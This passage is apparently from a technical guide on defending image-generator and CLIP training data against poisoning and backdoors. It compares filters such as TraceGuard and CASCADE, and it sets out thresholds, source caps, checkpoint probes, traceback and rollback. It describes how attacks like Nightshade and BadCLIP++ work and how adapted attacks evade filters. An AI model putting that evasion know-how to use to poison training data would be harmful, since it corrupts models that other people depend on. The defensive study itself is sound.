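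$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

the effect of adding one more such item. One extra photograph of a rare breed might help a model recognise that breed considerably, while one extra picture containing grass changes almost nothing. An effective backdoor must be strong at some point, because a few samples take the model from ignoring the trigger to obeying it. If some natural feature is even stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's, so flagging it first is reasonable.

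To measure strength without knowing the trigger, the researchers trained 100,000 small classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training image affected the output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another and removed the images that appeared most often in these groups. In eight tests, this raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 11–76% to 83–85%, close to normal. An earlier method, which assumes that poisoned images don't help a model classify clean ones, did slightly better in six of the tests but worse in the two where the poisoned images had correct labels and no pixel changes apart from the trigger.

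The strongest-feature assumption can fail too. When 5% of the data was poisoned, training on half the dataset included so many poison samples that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The trigger stood out only when the researchers trained on random 30% subsets instead.

This method takes too much compute to use on image generators. At 100 card-hours each, training 100,000 CLIP models of the size Huang and colleagues used would take ten million card-hours. Li and colleagues also assume that poisoned items must have a strong combined influence, but they look for signs of it by comparing each item's image neighbours with its text neighbours, which doesn't require training the target model.

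## Comparing image neighbours with text neighbours

An alignment score is computed from one pair at a time, and most cluster methods work in a single feature space. Another approach is to check whether the pairs nearest to an item by image are also near it by caption. The images nearest to Biscuit's photograph should show other dogs on beaches and have similar captions. If their captions are all about cats, at least one caption is probably wrong.

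### Neighbour support on five pairs

Li and colleagues measure this with neighbour support. Let $t_i$ be the embedding of caption $i$, scaled to length 1, and let $N_x(i)$ be the $k$ other pairs whose images are nearest to image $i$. The image-to-text support of pair $i$ is

$$S_{x \to y}(i) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in N_x(i)} t_i \cdot t_j,$$

which is the average similarity between its caption and theirs. Text-to-image support works the other way round, by finding the nearest captions and averaging the similarity of their images. The researchers use ten neighbours, but two are enough for these invented pairs:

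| Pair | Image embedding | Caption embedding | Image-to-text support | Text-to-image support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Dog 2 | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Cat 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Cat 2 | (0.28, 0.96) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Poison: cat with a dog caption | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The poisoned image's two nearest neighbours are the cat images. Its caption has a similarity of 0 to one of their captions and 0.28 to the other, so its image-to-text support is 0.14. The clean pairs would score higher in a larger dataset, where their two nearest neighbours would rarely include the wrong animal or a poison sample.

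An alignment score would probably catch this pair too. Neighbours help more when the scoring model wrongly accepts a caption, because they show how other people described similar pictures. But if an attacker plants 300 similar cat pictures with captions about dogs, each picture's nearest neighbours may be the other planted ones, whose captions would make its own look correct.

### Finding honest mistakes

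*LEMoN* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2024) uses neighbours to find accidental caption errors. Its score adds three distances: from the image to its own caption, from that caption to the captions of the nearest images, and from the image to the images with the nearest captions. Neighbours count for less if they are far away or if their own captions and images match poorly.

The improvement over CLIP similarity was modest. With 40% of captions deliberately swapped, LEMoN raised the AUC from 93.8% to 95.6% on COCO and from 64.1% to 70.4% on chest X-rays, but did slightly worse on the photo collection Flickr30k. These results depended on tuning the settings with labelled examples. With fixed settings, CLIP similarity did better than LEMoN on three of the four caption datasets.

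The researchers also checked the 200 most suspicious pairs from the original Flickr30k. LEMoN was correct on 41% of them and CLIP similarity on 32.5%. The researchers warn that such tools may flag rare concepts and under-represented languages, and they recommend expert review over automatic deletion.

### Why a working attack might leave traces

Honest errors are scattered, but poison samples have to work together. TraceGuard, the filter that Li and colleagues described in September 2026, relies on this difference. Let $J$ measure how strongly a model shows the behaviour the attacker wants. The researchers approximate the increase in $J$ caused by the poison as

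$$\Delta J \approx \epsilon \sum_z I(z),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the poison's share of the data, $z$ is a pattern that several poison samples share, and $I(z)$ is the effect of the samples with that pattern. If the attack works, at least one $I(z)$ must be large, and it must be larger still when $\epsilon$ is small.

$I(z)$ depends on how many poison samples share the pattern and on whether they push the model's weights in the same direction. For one layer of the model, two samples' pushes, $g_i$ and $g_j$, agree to the extent that

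$$\langle g_i, g_j \rangle = \langle h_i, h_j \rangle \langle \delta_i, \delta_j \rangle$$

is large. Here $h$ is a sample's input to the layer, and $\delta$ is the gradient of the training loss at the layer's output. Samples that teach the same false lesson should have similar $\delta$, so they reinforce each other if their $h$ are also similar.

A defender can't measure these quantities before training the model, so TraceGuard uses ready-made CLIP embeddings to look for repeated phrases and for items whose image and text neighbours don't match. Li and colleagues call it an "empirical prediction" that poison will stand out in those embeddings, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. Ordinary data can also look like poison, as 200 photographs captioned "Biscuit" would.

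To test the prediction, the researchers weakened five attacks without changing the amount of poison. The stronger the attack, the further the poison's feature values moved from those of clean data.

### Six features

TraceGuard computes six numbers for each pair:

- Image-to-text support, as in the example above.
- Text-to-image support, also as above.
- Neighbour disagreement. The program goes from an item to its nearest images and then to the captions nearest theirs. It repeats this in the opposite order and measures how much the destinations differ.
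- Support gap. This is how far an item's similarity to its neighbours drops between the space in which they are nearest and the other space.
- Phrase frequency, the share of the dataset that contains the caption's most common phrase.
- Phrase removal gain, the largest rise in image-to-text support from deleting one phrase. If an attacker adds "banana" to a caption about a bus, deleting the word makes the caption more like those of other buses.

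The table shows the percentage of poison that each feature caught at a cut-off that discarded 5% of clean pairs:

| Feature | BadCLIP | Shadowcast | MP-Nav | Text-Guided Backdoor | Concept-Guided Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | 0 | 17 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Text-to-image support | 4 | 6 | 80 | 6 | 8 |
| Neighbour disagreement | 16 | 90 | 75 | 9 | 29 |
| Support gap | 8 | 70 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
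| Phrase frequency | 28 | 2 | 0 | 100 | 58 |
| Phrase removal gain | 4 | 72 | 55 | 5 | 8 |

Neighbour support alone did badly on most of these attacks, and no single feature worked on all five.

### Deciding what to remove, and how much

The six features have different scales, so TraceGuard converts each into a ranking and combines them into five:

1. The geometric mean of the two support rankings.
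2. The higher of an item's ranks for phrase removal gain and phrase frequency.
3. The higher of its ranks for phrase removal gain and support gap.
4. Neighbour disagreement alone.
5. The item's highest rank on any of the six features.

It then counts how many of the five rankings place each item in their most suspicious 10%. It chooses one ranking as a base, favouring one whose top items also have high counts.

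To choose how much to remove without knowing how much poison there is, the program tries fixed shares of the base ranking, from 1% to 70%. For each share $p$, the contrast $c$ is the average count inside the group minus the average outside it. The program considers only shares with a contrast of at least 1 and picks the one with the highest $p(c - 2)$. With invented contrasts, it would pick 5%:

| Share $p$ | Contrast $c$ | $p(c - 2)$ |
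|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 | 0.018 |
| 2% | 3.6 | 0.032 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 0.060 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.030 |
| 20% | 1.5 | −0.100 |

TraceGuard treats this group as a first guess. It next looks for phrases that are common in the group but rare in the whole dataset, and forms a new group from every item containing them. It also looks for a small set of top items separated from the rest by a sharp drop in a feature's value. If any of these alternative groups qualifies, TraceGuard removes the qualifying group with the highest contrast. On MP-Nav, the first guess included 5% of the poison and 20.1% of the clean data, while the final choice included all of the poison and 4.4% of the clean data.

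### Results on 19 attacks

TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poison on average, more than twice as much as VDC or CLIPScore, and never less than 90%. It also discarded 5.4% of the clean pairs on average, and 16.2% in one case. When models were trained on the filtered data, the attack success rate was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 tests and at most 10% in 17.

The choice of pairs mattered more than the number removed. BadCLIP++ succeeded 4.2% of the time after TraceGuard, but 88.8% of the time after random removal of the same number of pairs. These figures are averages of three training runs. Some other results may be less stable, since TokenSwap still succeeded 39.2% of the time in the main comparison but only 6.3% in a later control experiment.

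ToxicTextCLIP survived although TraceGuard removed 91.3% of its poison. Its success rate was 93.1% before filtering and 94.0% afterwards. *ToxicTextCLIP* describes how the attack generates many natural captions for a target class, choosing ones whose background details also suit that class. Li and colleagues trained further models to find out why it survived:

| What they removed | Attack success rate |
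|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| Everything TraceGuard selected | 91.7% |
| Only the poison TraceGuard found | 79.0% |
| All the poison | 1.6% |
| Random clean pairs, as many as TraceGuard removed | 94.4% |

The poison that TraceGuard missed was enough to sustain the attack. Removing clean pairs may have strengthened the attack, though each figure comes from one training run. CLIPScore found only slightly more of this poison in the main comparison but roughly halved the attack's success. Which samples get through may therefore matter as much as how many.

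### Attackers who know the method

Li and colleagues also adapted three attacks to evade TraceGuard. They varied the wording of the captions, altered the images to make their neighbours agree, or did both:

| Attack | Recall | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 100% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++, eight wordings | 100% | 87.2% | 9.0% |
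| BadCLIP++, four wordings and altered images | 1% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| MP-Nav, original | 100% | 94.3% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav, eight wordings and altered images | 75% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 100% | 26.5% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, two wordings | 12.7% | 33.9% | 16.5% |

For BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, the altered images ruined the attack, which supports the idea that an attacker can't hide the pattern without losing its effect. Text-Guided Backdoor is a counterexample. Using two wordings instead of one cut recall from 100% to 12.67%, and the unfiltered attack worked about as well as before, though its success varied a lot between training runs. The drop in recall is a particular concern for an image team because this attack uses a natural word as its trigger, much like the "cool" backdoor in image generators.

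### Small amounts of poison, and none at all

In tests with varying amounts of BadCLIP++ poison, TraceGuard found none of it at any of the four non-zero rates below 5%, although it removed 10% of each dataset. At 20% poison, it found all of it and removed almost no clean pairs. The misses are hard to reconcile with the main comparison, where TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poison even though the published removal figures imply that only about 0.3% of the dataset was poisoned. Success at a given poison rate may therefore depend on which clean pairs surround the poison.

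TraceGuard performed less well against other attacks at higher poison rates. Its recall on Concept-Guided Backdoor fell from 100% at 10% poison to 3.4% at 20%. On TokenSwap at 25% poison, it found every poisoned sample but also removed a third of the clean data.

TraceGuard also missed poison when a dataset contained several attacks. In a dataset with four attacks, it found at least 90% of the poison from three of them but less than 1% of the BadCLIP++ poison. When only BadCLIP++ and a patch attack were present, it found all the BadCLIP++ poison but only 4.7% of the patch attack's poison. TraceGuard removes a single group, which may not cover every attack.

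On clean data, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of each single-source dataset and 20% of a mixed one. The procedure has no step for deciding that a dataset is clean. If no group stands out, it falls back on the top 1% of its base ranking.

The mixed dataset contained equal numbers of pairs from several sources, but TraceGuard discarded 41.4% of those from Conceptual Captions, whose captions come from web alt text, and only about 6% to 7% of those from COCO, whose captions people wrote for the dataset. A team that merges a web crawl with a curated collection could lose much of the crawl, so it should try the filter on each large source separately.

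### Dependence on the encoder

The main results use a CLIP model called ViT-B/32. Li and colleagues repeated the filtering with four other encoders and the same settings. Averaging their published figures over the 19 attacks gives a much less impressive picture:

| Encoder | Mean recall | Mean FPR |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 72% | 6% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 67% | 5% |
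| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 63% | 13% |
| SigLIP Base | 28% | 9% |

Recall was often close to either 100% or zero, depending on the encoder. On BadCLIP++, it was 100% with ResNet-50 and 1% with ViT-B/16. The settings may suit the default encoder particularly well, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which encoder will give high recall. These results are a strong reason not to expect 98% recall on a new attack.

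### A rival method

*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CASCADE, which also combines a caption check with a search for groups. A small network predicts each caption's embedding from its image. CASCADE's reference set of suspected poison is the 100 pairs whose real captions differ most from the prediction in their similarity to the image. It then removes uncertain pairs whose captions resemble those in this set.

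On nine backdoors in Conceptual Captions, with 0.5% of the data poisoned, CASCADE could catch all the poison at an average false positive rate of 5.8%. Against attackers who knew the method, the rate rose to between 8.8% and 11.4%. Finding the cut-off that catches all the poison requires knowing which samples are poisoned, so a real team would probably do worse. CASCADE also relies on poisoned captions fitting their images badly and resembling one another, so truthful captions, like those in Shadowcast, would give it little signal.

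Chen and colleagues didn't test TraceGuard, and the two papers report very different results for the local-density detector that both used for comparison. It found 7.4% of the poison on average in the TraceGuard tests. In the CASCADE tests, it could find all the poison at a false positive rate of 7.9%. Different attacks, datasets and cut-offs may explain part of the gap, but the gap is so large that neither paper's ranking of methods is a safe guide. Li and colleagues plan to release TraceGuard's code once their paper is accepted, which would make independent tests easier.

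### Using it for an image generator

TraceGuard's tests cover image-text encoders and VLMs, so using it to protect an image generator is an extrapolation. It should be able to detect plain dirty-label poison, because many cat images with captions about dogs disturb the neighbourhoods in both the image and text spaces. Its performance against Nightshade is harder to predict. If CLIP still places the altered dog images among ordinary ones, their neighbours will have captions about dogs too, and neighbour support will look normal. A small logo on a backpack may barely move the image's embedding.

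Recaptioning with a VLM could make phrase frequency less informative, because VLMs tend to reuse the same phrases. It may also erase an attacker's repeated wording, so a team could run the comparison on both the web captions and the new ones.

The largest dataset in the tests had 591,753 pairs, and processing it took three to four hours on a machine with six H100 graphics cards. If the time grew in proportion, 1.3 billion pairs would take nine months to a year on the same machine. Splitting the data into random batches would not work, because with 1,000 poison samples in 1.3 billion pairs, a batch of 600,000 would contain fewer than one on average, leaving no shared pattern to find.

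Splitting by concept would keep the poisoned pairs together. At Shan and colleagues' figure of 0.1%, the concept "dog" would have about 1.3 million pairs, roughly twice as many as in the largest test.

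## Setting thresholds and acting on a flag

Suppose a batch of 10 million pairs contains 500 poison samples, and a caption check performs as well as Shan and colleagues measured on plain mislabelled pairs, with 89% recall at a 10% false positive rate. The check would remove 445 poison samples and about a million clean pairs, so only about 0.04% of the pairs it removed would be poison. A flag from this check is therefore very weak evidence against any single pair.

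### Why published precision doesn't carry over

If a share $\pi$ of the data is poison, and a check has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1 - \pi)}.$$

Shan and colleagues reported alignment-score precisions of 91% on mislabelled pairs and 63% on Nightshade images. Solving for $\pi$ shows that the test sets were about 53% and 27% poison, respectively. In the batch of 10 million, the share is 0.005%. For even one in ten flagged pairs to be poison at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.04%.

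Counting flags by concept makes a weak check more useful. Suppose all 500 poison samples have captions about dogs, and the batch has 10,000 clean dog pairs. If all 10,500 pairs were clean, the check would flag about 1,050 of them, give or take 30. With the poison included, it flags about 1,445, which is far too many to be chance. The method is much less useful for rare concepts. If an attacker hid 24 Nightshade images among 1,200 clean pairs about aliens, a check with 47% recall would flag about 11 of them, along with about 120 clean pairs. The number of clean flags varies by about 10 by chance, so the attack wouldn't stand out.

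Some concepts always get low alignment scores even when their data is clean, so the team should compare each concept's flag rate with its rate in an earlier version of the dataset.

### How much poison can remain

A team should set a threshold by how much poison would remain relative to a concept's clean pairs, not by recall alone. For Nightshade images, Shan and colleagues' 2% rule gives the amount needed for 90% success, but smaller amounts also do harm. When a model was trained with 25 poison samples, raters found only 40% of its correctly drawn pictures usable.

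A cautious team might therefore allow only a tenth of the 2%, or 0.2%. This limit is a guess with a safety margin, and no experiment has tested it. The table applies it to a batch of 10 million pairs with the same mix of concepts as LAION-Aesthetic:

| Concept | Related clean pairs | Poison for 90% success | Poison allowed to remain | Recall needed if an attacker plants 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
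| night | 169,000 | 3,380 | 338 | 32% |
| dragon | 10,400 | 208 | 21 | 96% |
| fantasy | 4,700 | 94 | 9 | 98% |
| alien | 1,200 | 24 | 2 | 99.6% |

An alignment score could meet the target for "night" but not for the other three. Small concepts need other checks, some of which are practical because there are few pairs to check. At ten seconds a pair, one person could look at every "alien" pair in under four hours, which would find false captions but not Nightshade images.

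Art styles may need a lower limit than objects. Shan and colleagues found that mislabelled pairs corrupted styles more easily, probably because a style affects the whole picture.

For an update to an existing model, it is safer to count only the clean pairs in the update. An update of 100,000 pairs might contain 100 about dogs, and 0.2% of 100 is less than one poison sample. Adding several thousand dog pairs from an older, well-checked dataset would raise the limit.

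### What stricter checks cost

Within one concept, a check multiplies the ratio of poison to clean pairs by

$$\frac{1 - r}{1 - f},$$

where $r$ and $f$ are its recall and false positive rate for that concept. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found that a CLIP cut-off strict enough to remove half of their Nightshade images also removed 21% of the clean data. The ratio therefore fell only to 0.5/0.79, or 63% of what it was. If the same cut-off removed 40% of the clean pairs about a rare subject, the ratio would fall only to 83%. If it removed more than half, the check would help the attacker.

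The evidence on who loses most from strict filtering is patchy. TraceGuard removed much more from web captions than from COCO, which shows that losses can be very uneven between sources. Researchers have mostly warned about losses for minority languages rather than measured them. Shan and colleagues expect that discarding clean pairs with a high training loss would make a model worse at unusual pictures, but they didn't measure the effect.

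Removing poisoned pairs can also lower a model's score on ordinary inputs. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, TraceGuard removed all the MP-Nav poison, and the score fell by 14 percentage points. It fell by 17 points in a comparison run that removed the same number of pairs, chosen with full knowledge of which were poison. On Text-Guided Backdoor, however, filtering raised the score by 11 points. A team should therefore record removal rates by language, style and source, and test a small model on each group before adopting a stricter cut-off.

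### From a flag to a decision

1. **Quarantine the pair.** Take it out of the training set but keep the file, caption, scores and provenance record.
2. **Group the flags by source and concept.** A million scattered flags are mostly false alarms, but 300 flags on dog pictures from one uploader need an explanation.
3. **Compare each group with its provenance records.** A recent change of domain owner suggests swapped files. If the flagged pairs come from unrelated sites but share a captioning model, that model may be faulty.
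4. **Inspect a random sample.** Include unflagged pairs from the same source, and don't tell the reviewer which pairs the check flagged.
5. **Decide whether to remove single items or the whole source.**
6. **Log the decision.** Record the evidence, the reviewer, the check's version and the affected dataset versions.

The sample size limits what the team can conclude. If a reviewer looks at 60 random pairs from a group and finds nothing wrong, the share of bad pairs in the group is probably below 5%. A group of 2,000 could still contain nearly 100 bad pairs.

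If 34 of 50 sampled pictures from an account show cats with captions about dogs, the team should drop everything from that account, including the pairs that looked fine. One wrong caption in 50 is more likely to be an ordinary mistake, and removing that item is enough. On a photo-sharing site, the decision should apply to the account and not the whole domain. Looking at suspected Nightshade images won't show whether they are poisoned, so the team needs a detector or a clean copy of each picture for comparison.

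The log should record the finding, such as "34 of 50 captions wrong", without labelling the contributor an attacker. Li and colleagues warn against treating a removal as proof that a contributor meant harm.

A team that flags a million pairs will not review most of them. It can leave out the unreviewed pairs for common concepts. For rare concepts, it should consider returning pairs to the training set from long-established sources that show no suspicious pattern.

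### Capping what one source can contribute

A source cap limits how many pairs about one concept can come from a single source. Unlike the other checks, it doesn't require anyone to recognise the poison. If no source may supply more than 0.2% of a concept's pairs, an attacker needs at least ten sources to supply 2% of them. In the batch of 10 million, the cap would be 20 pairs per source for "dog" and 2 for "alien".

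On shared platforms, the team has to treat the uploader as the source. An attacker can open many accounts or buy many domains, so the team should count sites as one source when records show that they share an owner or server.

The cap can exclude most of a specialist site's images. If an illustrator has posted 300 drawings of aliens, it would exclude 298 of them, and those drawings might have supplied much of what the model could learn about the subject. The team could raise the cap for sources that a person has reviewed.

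### One batch through all three controls

This invented example follows the "dog" pairs in a batch of 10 million. Several attackers want the model to draw cats when a user asks for dogs.

- The batch has 10,000 clean dog pairs, of which 4,000 come from a published index with hashes and 6,000 from a new crawl.
- The attackers have planted 100 swapped files on lapsed domains, 500 mislabelled pairs on their own sites and 300 Nightshade images.
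- The team discards changed files from domains with new owners, which costs 20 clean dog pairs. It treats other changed files as new items and fetches their captions again.
- The caption check is an alignment score with 89% recall on mislabelled pairs, 47% recall on Nightshade images and a 10% false positive rate.
- A search for groups in feature space finds 80% of the mislabelled pairs and 20% of the Nightshade images that reach it, and removes 5% of the clean pairs. These last three figures are guesses.

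| Stage | Swapped files | Mislabelled pairs | Nightshade images | Clean dog pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 500 | 300 | 10,000 |
| After the hash and provenance check | 0 | 500 | 300 | 9,980 |
| After the caption check | 0 | 55 | 159 | 8,982 |
| After the group search | 0 | 11 | 127 | 8,533 |

Together, the controls removed 85% of the poison, but 138 samples remain, and the 0.2% limit allows only 17. The Nightshade images alone equal 1.5% of the clean dog pairs, not far below the 2% associated with 90% success.

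A cap of 20 pairs per site would help if the Nightshade images came from only five sites. In that case, 100 images would enter the pipeline and about 42 would survive, which is still too many. A detector like LightShed would probably remove nearly all of those.

### Why miss rates don't multiply

In Li and colleagues' comparison of 19 attacks, CLIPScore missed an average of 63% of the poison and VDC missed 53%. Together they would miss an average of 45%, assuming that within each attack, a sample that gets past one check is no more likely to get past the other. This estimate multiplies the two miss rates for each attack and then averages the results. Multiplying the overall averages instead gives about 34%, which is too low because the two checks tend to fail on the same attacks. Both missed all the MP-Nav poison, for example. If the checks miss the same samples as far as possible within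 each attack, the combined average rises to 49%.

An early check also changes which poison is left for a later check to find. The 500 mislabelled cats in the example would form an obvious cluster, but the 55 left after the caption check would form a much smaller one, of the pairs with the most plausible-looking captions. The later check's recall on these 55 would probably be lower than its recall on unfiltered poison. The only reliable way to measure the combined miss rate is to plant known poison samples in a copy of the data and run the whole pipeline on it.

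Recaptioning can correct some kinds of poison, but it can also introduce poison if an attacker fools the captioner into mislabeling images. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) showed this with their AMP attack in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*. A team also shouldn't rely on clean-label poison made for one generator failing on another. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues argue that it is likely to have little effect, but Nightshade worked well across generators.

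In this table, "tracing only" means that the records help a team find related items once it knows about a problem:

| Poison | Provenance and hashes | Alignment score on web captions | New captions | Group search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped file | Stops it if the hash is older than the swap | Finds most false captions | Corrects them | Should find large groups |
| False alt text | Tracing only | Finds most | Corrects it | Should find large groups |
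| Image that misleads the captioner | Tracing only | Misses it, as the web caption can be true | Creates the false caption | Untested |
| Nightshade image | Tracing only | Finds about half | Little effect | Untested on image generators |
| Visible trigger with a false caption | Tracing only | Often finds it | Corrects the caption | Finds most with a suitable encoder |
| Logo that no caption mentions | Tracing only | Misses it | Might name the logo | A VLM shown several images can find it |
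| Scattered parts of a copyrighted picture | Tracing only | Misses them | Little effect | Probably misses them |
| Changed pattern of which things appear together | Tracing only | Misses it | Little effect | Needs counts of pairs of features |

### Probing each new checkpoint

Since some poison will get through, a team should test every new checkpoint with a fixed set of prompts and compare the results with the previous checkpoint's. Ding and colleagues used a test that is easy to copy. They prompted each model with "a photo of" each of 1,000 common concepts, generated five pictures per concept, and computed how well each picture's CLIP embedding matched the prompt. They set the threshold at 0.236, a score that 90% of a clean model's pictures exceeded.

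Five pictures per concept are enough for a first look. If a clean model fails 10% of the time on every concept, about 9 concepts in 1,000 will have three or more failures out of five by chance. When Ding and colleagues poisoned a single concept with 1% of the fine-tuning data, only 12% of its pictures passed. A concept affected that badly would have three or more failures about 99% of the time. Real concepts vary in difficulty, so the team should look for changes since the previous checkpoint and generate perhaps 100 more pictures of any concept that got worse.

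Plain prompts seem to be enough to test a model for attacks on a concept. Shan and colleagues found that the attack success rate stayed between 89% and 91% whether they asked for a photo, a back view, a different colour or a painting in another style. Human raters judged the attacks slightly more successful than a CLIP classifier did, so an automatic test may understate the damage.

The team should also score how good the pictures look. In the single-concept tests, 92% of the wrong pictures passed an aesthetic cut-off, so an aesthetic score alone would have missed the attack. But when Ding and colleagues poisoned 100 concepts in Stable Diffusion 2.1, many of the pictures were just a block of colour. Of all the pictures, 85% passed the CLIP test and only 29% passed the aesthetic one.

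The prompts should include rare words, artists' names and brands, because these are the easiest to attack. A backdoor won't show up unless a prompt contains its trigger, but adding everyday adjectives and looking for repeated logos would improve the chance of finding one.

### When many concepts are poisoned at once

Poisoning one concept barely affects the others, but poisoning many can ruin the whole model. Ding and colleagues call this model implosion. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs, with 40 poison samples for each attacked concept. The table shows the share of pictures that passed the CLIP test:

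| Poisoned concepts | Poison in the fine-tuning set | Mislabelled poison, other concepts | Nightshade images, other concepts | Nightshade images, poisoned concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Does not apply |
| 100 | 8% | 65.6% | 71.7% | 81.0% |
| 250 | 20% | 43.5% | 62.5% | 60.4% |
| 500 | 40% | 34.0% | 54.8% | 58.4% |

When 100 concepts were poisoned with Nightshade images, the model drew those concepts better than the unpoisoned ones. Probes can therefore show that something is badly wrong without revealing which concepts the attackers chose.

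If only "bird" is poisoned, a model can learn to associate the word with chandeliers without changing how it handles other concepts. When hundreds of concepts are falsely linked to one another, too many training examples contradict each other for the model to fit them all. Ding and colleagues suggest that it then learns a kind of average, which often matches no recognisable object.

They measure this with a quantity called alignment difficulty. For a pair with image $x$ and caption $y$ in a dataset of $N$ pairs, it is

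$$\alpha D(x, y) + \frac{1 - \alpha}{N} \sum_{k} \left| D_{\text{img}}(x, x_k) - D_{\text{txt}}(y, y_k) \right|,$$

averaged over the dataset, with $\alpha = 0.8$. The first term is the distance between the image and its own caption. The second is large when images that are close together have captions that are far apart, or the reverse.

A team can compute alignment difficulty before training, so it could serve as an alarm for a whole batch. With 500 concepts poisoned by mislabelled pairs, it rose from 0.441 to 0.592. With 100 concepts poisoned by Nightshade images, it rose only to 0.446, although the model was already much worse. The values also depend on the dataset, so no single cut-off will work everywhere.

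### Tracing bad pictures to their data

Once a probe fails, the easiest step is to search the provenance records for pairs about the concept it tests that entered the dataset after the last good checkpoint. If there are too many to inspect, traceback methods can narrow the search.

In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) start from one input that a classifier got wrong. Their program groups the training items by how they affect the model's weights, then uses a fast approximation of unlearning to find and discard groups that the error doesn't depend on. It repeats this until only the responsible items remain. Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, precision was over 98.4% and recall over 96.8%. High precision matters because a false positive can lead to a false accusation.

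This method may be less effective on image-caption data from the web, which is very unbalanced. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that it did less well when the training data was unbalanced.

For image generators, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, describe a way to rank training images by their influence on a generated picture. They begin with a slow method that makes the model unlearn the generated picture. If $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\theta'$ the model after unlearning, the influence of training pair $z$ is

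$$L(z, \theta') - L(z, \theta_0),$$

where $L$ is the training loss. A large increase means that forgetting the picture also made the model forget that pair. This takes 2.28 hours per picture for a dataset of about 100,000 images. At that rate, one query over 1.3 billion images would take more than three years on one graphics card.

Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the slow method's rankings from ordinary image and text embeddings, which cut the time to 18.7 milliseconds. To test the network, they removed the 4,000 highest-ranked images for each picture, retrained the model from scratch, and measured how much worse it reproduced the picture. Removing the fast method's top-ranked images increased the loss, relative to removing random images, by about 81% as much as removing the slow method's.

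They also applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and LAION-400M, but retraining that model was too expensive, so they only compared the fast rankings with the slow ones. The method ranks images by influence but doesn't measure how much influence each one had, and they didn't test it on poisoned data. It should be able to find cat pictures captioned as dogs. Nightshade images may be harder to find, because the search first selects the 100,000 nearest images by CLIP embedding, and an altered dog picture may not be close to the cat that the model drew.

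A team could run the search on several dozen bad pictures and count which sources keep appearing near the top of the results. It would then quarantine and inspect those sources as it would any other flagged group.

### Rolling back and retraining

Further training on clean data is a poor way to repair a badly poisoned model. Ding and colleagues tried it on a model that had imploded after attacks on 500 concepts with Nightshade images:

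| Clean pairs in the extra training | Pictures that passed the CLIP test |
|---|---|
| None | 56.6% |
| 5,000 | 66.0% |
| 10,000 | 70.2% |
| 20,000 | 71.5% |
| 30,000 | 73.3% |
| Never poisoned | 90.0% |

One recommended response is to return to the last good checkpoint. The dataset versions in the provenance records show which checkpoints came before the bad batch. The team should also run the new probes on the chosen checkpoint, since the poison may have entered earlier than thought. The team can then remove the responsible data and retrain from that checkpoint.

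Rollback is much cheaper if the poison arrived in a recent update. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion from scratch took 150,000 GPU hours and cost about $600,000, according to Shan and colleagues. A team that keeps only its newest checkpoint might have to pay for a full training run to remove the effect of a few hundred pictures. It also needs to trace any add-ons built on the poisoned model and any synthetic images from the model that went into later datasets.
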